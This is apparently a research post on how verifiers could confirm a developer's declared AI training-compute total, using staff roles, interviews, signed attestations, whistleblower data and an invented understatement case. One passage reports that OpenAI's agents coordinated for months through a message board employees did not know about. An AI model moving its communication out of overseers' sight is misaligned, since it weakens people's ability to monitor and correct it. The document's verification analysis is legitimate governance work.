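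The new controls increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. If the monitoring models share a run's chips, an engineer who counts all the chip time as training will overestimate the total.

### Who can still read the records

An AI agent that repairs a training run has to read much the same records as an engineer. Using an agent means one fewer person does the work, but the records still exist, and anyone with permission to open them can work out the run's total scale.

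Agents create records of their own as well. To write its September report, OpenAI classified what its researchers' agents had worked on and whether they had succeeded, which would have been much harder to do for conversations between people. It also kept figures on how many GPUs each class of model used. When it restricted work on Astra, a model that it had not yet released, Astra's GPU allocation fell by 59.2% in a week and that of other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These numbers reveal something that OpenAI didn't state:

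0.592 × Astra's allocation × 0.85 = 0.172 × the other models' allocation

The other models must have had about 2.9 times Astra's allocation, so Astra had roughly a quarter of the total before the fall. The figures cover only certain reinforcement learning work and are shares rather than FLOP totals, but an employee who could see the GPU counts behind the percentages would know much more.

Automation might increase the number of people who can work out a run's scale. An engineer who doesn't know the parameter formula can ask an agent with access to the run for its total FLOP and get an answer in seconds. But if the agent can read the log and is permitted to give its user only a short summary, fewer people will know the total than when engineers read the log themselves.

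Some records may also go unread. According to Forlini, OpenAI's agents worked together for months before the Hugging Face attack, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees didn't know about. In a highly automated run, the log could likewise record the true total at every step without any engineer reading it. Staff could then honestly tell a verifier that they didn't know the figure, even though some of them could have looked it up at any time.

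### Which roles are hardest to keep uninformed

The table ranks roles by how hard it would be for a developer to keep the people in them from knowing or working out the true total scale of a new frontier run. The ranking assumes that the developer would accept some delay but not a much worse model. The order is a judgement based on what each job requires and how much of it people still do.

| Place | Role | How the job reveals the total | What secrecy or automation could change |
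|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training lead, and whoever sets the full run's learning rate | They need the model's size and the token budget | Very little for the lead, whose decisions people still make |
| 2 | Compute allocator, cloud provider's capacity staff | They know the chips and dates, which usually gives the total to within a factor of 2 | They may not know the model or its purpose, but they will know about the booking |
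| 3 | Runtime engineer, specialist in numerical faults | Some faults appear only at full scale or require a map of the model | Agents could reduce them to a few people with very wide access |
| 4 | Checkpoint engineer, data-loader engineer | Their files contain the step number and either the model's shape or the tokens used | It depends on who can open the files from the real run |
| 5 | On-call engineer | The log shows the steps, the time per step and often the chip count | Software handles most hardware faults, and agents now help with the rest |
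| 6 | Person who prepares the European notification | The job requires a total | Colleagues could supply a false one |
| 7 | Mixture lead, evaluator who follows the run | Each needs one of the two inputs to the parameter formula | Neither needs the other input |
| 8 | Storage engineer, network engineer, researcher who works only on small runs | They see file sizes, traffic or a fitted curve | Targets for speed and capacity are enough for the engineers, and small runs for the researcher |
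| 9 | Data-centre technician, person preparing one data source, tester of the finished model | The work doesn't depend on the total | Most of them won't know it even if the developer makes no special effort |

The second and third places are the most debatable. A runtime engineer can usually estimate the run's total scale better than an allocator can, but the allocator ranks higher because agents do far more monitoring than planning, and people still decide which project gets the chips. If agents took over that decision too, the order would probably change.

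The person who prepares the notification ranks only sixth because the ranking concerns the true total. That person would be near the top if it concerned the declared total.

The order would differ for some runs. If a team of ten reproduced an old model, one engineer might hold the third, fourth and fifth places and would be as hard to keep uninformed as the lead. If a separate team's reinforcement learning took half of the compute, the pretraining engineers would rank below the person who adds up the stages, provided the teams gave that person honest figures.

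## Choosing whom to question about a declared total

A verifier who doubts a declared total might start with the training lead, the hardest person to keep uninformed. But the lead may also have supplied the false figure. Engineers lower in the ranking know less, but most of them had no part in the declaration and so have less reason to lie about it.

### Why a large staff is hard to silence

Three of the methods that Baker and colleagues propose (whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work) rely on the difficulty of getting hundreds of people to collude. None of them needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year, and expect many of the technical methods to take longer. Staff can also expose attempts to defeat the technical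 checks, since somebody has to tamper with the chips.

The argument gets weaker as the group gets smaller. If each accomplice has a 5% chance of talking, whatever the others do, 60 people would keep the secret about one time in 20, but two people would keep it nine times in ten. The verifier's real odds would probably be worse, because a violator could choose loyal people and, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, keep them under surveillance.

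Baker and colleagues suggest that if AI agents replace most engineers, developers should be required to train the agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Anyone who removed that training would become another potential witness.

Some proposals for strict limits rely little on staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and check this mainly by tracking chips and monitoring their use. Interviews and whistleblowers have a bigger role in enforcing its limits on research.

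### Which employees could expose which violation

Baker and colleagues match types of violation to the employees who would know about them:

| Violation | Employees who would have information |
|---|---|
| False declaration of a known activity | Researchers and engineers who contribute to the activity; officials who discuss, order or coordinate the violation; specialists who defeat the technical checks |
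| Undeclared use of a known cluster | Researchers and engineers who work on the undeclared activity, or on a permitted one altered to hide it; officials; specialists who defeat the checks; staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
| Undeclared chips | Researchers and engineers, as for a known cluster; officials; staff who defeat the checks; people who design, build, run or guard the data centre; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

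An understated total is a false declaration of a known activity, and "researchers and engineers who contribute" is too broad a list of witnesses for that violation. It includes the data-loader engineer, who could contradict the token count, but also the person who cleaned one collection of web pages and never learned how much text the run used. A verifier who picked five people at random from this group might find nobody who could help.

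The table also lists cluster management staff only for undeclared uses, but whoever booked the chips could expose an understated total just as well. It does include finance and procurement staff, who may know how many chips the company paid for and whom a list of technical roles can easily miss.

### Letting staff check a declaration in private

Baker and colleagues describe how engineers could see the declaration without the verifier learning the developer's secrets. In their simplest version:

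1. The developer puts its claims on a personal computer, including how it divided its computing among projects.
2. An employee reads the claims that concern their own work. Representatives of the developer and the verifier are both in the room, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
3. The verifier takes a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, to check that the employee saw the same claims the developer made elsewhere.
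4. In a separate conversation, the employee tells the verifier whether the claims match what they know.

The verifier should hold that conversation in a building it has secured. Encrypted messages don't protect an employee whose employer has a camera in the office or controls the computer. The developer would have to send relevant employees there regularly, and every visit would be the same length so that a longer one didn't reveal who had reported something.

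A developer could send the wrong people to be questioned. To check for this, the verifier can look up each person's publications and social media profiles, and test whether they know what their job requires. For example, someone introduced as an on-call engineer should be able to explain what a rank is. An impostor could also report the deception.

Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to questions that both sides have agreed on. Employees could then tell their employer if a verifier pressed them for trade secrets. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at a facility, and suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Scher and Thiergart recommend neutral places and guarantees of safety. Oversight by the researcher's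 own country could conflict with that recommendation, because an official from that country may protect the researcher from an aggressive inspector but may also frighten the researcher into silence, especially if the government ordered the false declaration.

Scher would sponsor research into lie detectors and use even weak results as a reason to investigate further, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better ones because governments could abuse them. This disagreement matters less when the questions are about specific numbers, because a verifier can compare the answers with each other and with written logs.

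### Asking five people to sign

Scher also proposes that organisations regularly submit attestations signed by several independent employees, for example five or more from different divisions. Scher bases this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false statements. Scher designed the attestations for a ban on certain research, so the signatories would state that no such research was under way or planned.

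The method would need changing for a compute total. If all five signed the total, most would be vouching for something a colleague had told them. It would be better for each to sign for a figure from their own work, such as the number of chips, the token count or the size of a checkpoint.

Scher warns that attestations would be "ineffective against a highly competent adversary". Such a developer could choose five loyal employees as signatories, or give false figures to five honest ones. Letting the verifier choose the signatories would make it harder to rely on loyal employees, and it would be difficult to deceive people who read their figures directly from the run.

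### An invented case

In this invented example, a developer trains a model on 3 × 10^26 FLOP and declares 8 × 10^25, which takes the run from three times the Californian threshold to just below it. Every parameter of the model is active, and the chips are H100s calculating in BF16. The developer tells the truth about the size of the model and the length of the run, and lies about the tokens and the chips:

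| | True | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 50 trillion | 13.3 trillion |
| Chips | 100,000 | 26,700 |
| Duration | 88 days | 88 days |
| MFU | 40% | 40% |
| **Total FLOP** | **3 × 10^26** | **8 × 10^25** |

The declared figures give the same total by both standard formulas, so nobody could find the lie by checking the arithmetic. The verifier asks four people one question each:

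| Person | Question | Answers that contradict the declaration | Answers that fit both totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | What is the highest rank you saw in an error message? | 26,700 or more, such as 71,204 | Anything lower |
| Storage engineer | How large was one full checkpoint? | A size far outside 8 to 16 terabytes | 14 terabytes, the true size |
| Data-loader engineer | What is the highest token count you remember, and from what date? | 50 trillion at the end, or 9 trillion after 16 days | 9 trillion, with no date |
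| Evaluator who followed the run | What was the step number of the last checkpoint you tested? | None, unless the verifier knows the batch size | 1 million, the true number |

An error on rank 71,204 means the job had at least 71,205 chips. The developer might reply that it had miscounted the chips but calculated the total correctly. That would require an MFU of no more than 15% for 88 days, which is below the usual range.

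A low rank proves much less. If faults struck the 100,000 chips at random, an engineer who remembered only one fault would have a 27% chance of naming a rank below 26,700. If the engineer remembered three, the chance that all three ranks were below 26,700 would fall to 2%. If the developer had divided the job into separately numbered replicas, as Meta did, an honest engineer could have repaired hundreds of faults without seeing a high rank.

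The storage engineer's answer fits both totals because the developer declared the model's size honestly. At the usual 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint takes 14 terabytes whether the run used 13.3 trillion tokens or 50 trillion. The developer could instead have declared the true number of tokens and a false size of 267 billion parameters, which also gives a total of 8 × 10^25. The data-loader engineer's answer would then have matched the declaration, but the storage engineer's would have exposed the lie, because a model of the declared size should have a checkpoint of about 3.7 terabytes, not 14.

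The date on which an engineer saw the token count matters. The real run read 0.57 trillion tokens a day and passed the declared 13.3 trillion in its fourth week, so a data-loader engineer who left the project before then never saw a count above the declared total. But after 16 days the real run had already read 9.1 trillion tokens, when the declared run would have read only 2.4 trillion.

The evaluator's answer is useful only when combined with another. A million steps could mean 13.3 million tokens per step, as the declaration implies, or 50 million. If somebody on the data team remembers a batch of 50 million tokens, the two answers together give a total of 50 trillion, though neither alone contradicts the declaration. The developer might say that it used the large batch only near the end, so the verifier should also ask when the batch reached that size.

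### Why separate readings are worth more than repeated ones

A verifier doesn't know in advance which figures are false. But to understate the total consistently, a developer has to falsify the parameters or the tokens in one formula, and the chips, their speed, the duration or the MFU in the other. A verifier who asks about all of these will therefore ask about at least one false figure. If the declared duration is true, asking ten people only about the duration won't expose the false total.

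A more careful developer could understate both figures, declaring 516 billion parameters and 25.8 trillion tokens, each just over half the true number. This again gives 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could then claim that the storage engineer's 14 terabytes reflects an unusual file format, and that the data-loader engineer misremembered the 50 trillion tokens. Either excuse might be believable alone, but both together are much less so, because the two discrepancies would have unrelated causes and yet the declared figure is the lower one in both.

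Questioning several people who read the same dashboard adds little to questioning one of them. Suppose any given source has a 10% chance of being wrong. Three engineers who copied a total from one dashboard would all be wrong 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they had used three independent sources. Real sources are rarely independent, because colleagues talk and some programs share a configuration file, so the true figure would be somewhere in between.

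A dashboard is also easier to falsify than a number the run depends on. Changing the ranks or the data loader's position could break the run. A developer could instead change only the values engineers see, but it would have to do so in several systems without anyone noticing, while tracing a fault, that those values differ from the real ones.

The verifier should therefore interview each person separately and ask how they know the figure. If the developer must keep records and hand them over on request, as Scher also proposes, the verifier can ask for the log from the day the engineer mentioned.

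### Who speaks up, and what happens to them

Asking the right people helps only if some of them answer honestly. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly sampled public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Some results are ranges because the sources had gaps.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
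|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their jobs unjustly | 20–30% |
| Harmed their careers | 43–57% |

Half of these whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% had gone to an outsider by their last report. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Four sought anonymity and got it, but two of them later lost it.

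As Beri and Baker point out, the low figure for anonymity is probably misleading because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. The sample also includes only people who reported successfully, so it can't show what share of witnesses stay silent. The finding about moral motives looks more solid, since an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found that integrity, justice and altruism came first.

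The finding that at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing may matter more for a compute declaration. An engineer who remembers rank 71,204 doesn't know that any wrongdoing has occurred. The study is therefore better evidence about the few people who have seen both totals than about the many who hold one piece of information. A verifier will usually have to approach people in the larger group and ask.

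Money could persuade more people to come forward. Only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers might need more because they may give up very well-paid careers. Rewards also attract bad reports. The commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Baker and colleagues would pay only when a verifier can confirm the allegation independently.

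### What the law protects

Most of the engineers in the invented case would rely on an older section of California's Labor Code, because SB 53's special protection covers only Californian employees responsible for assessing or managing risk. Kodama and Chen explain that the older section protects any California-based employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law, including SB 53. The report can go to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

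That leaves some gaps for the witnesses a verifier most needs:

- The section also covers employees who give information to a public body's inquiry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation. An engineer who answers a question about ranks, without having seen the declaration, may not have such a belief.
- It doesn't mention violations of foreign law. If a run crossed the European threshold but not the Californian one, an engineer in San Francisco who reported a false European notification might not be protected.
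- A technician at a data centre in another state would need that state's law or a federal one.

Confidentiality agreements can also discourage people from talking. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but few employees can be sure of this beforehand. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to an American official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An international inspector is neither, so a treaty that relied on interviews would probably need its own protection for the people interviewed.

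Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. Since August 2026, the Whistleblowing Directive has also given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. They can report through an online tool run by the AI Office. Engineers with American contracts would lack much of this protection, though the Code's promise isn't limited to Europe.

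### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026, and the two sides still give different reasons. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

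OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR.

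Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

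Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and the dispute wasn't about a training total. But Korbak, much like an engineer questioned by a verifier, had to decide what to tell an outside investigator on his employer's behalf. If OpenAI's account is correct, staff can break confidentiality rules while doing such work; if Korbak's is correct, they can lose their jobs for doing it. In either case, an engineer would be safer if the developer and the verifier agreed in advance on a written list of permitted questions.
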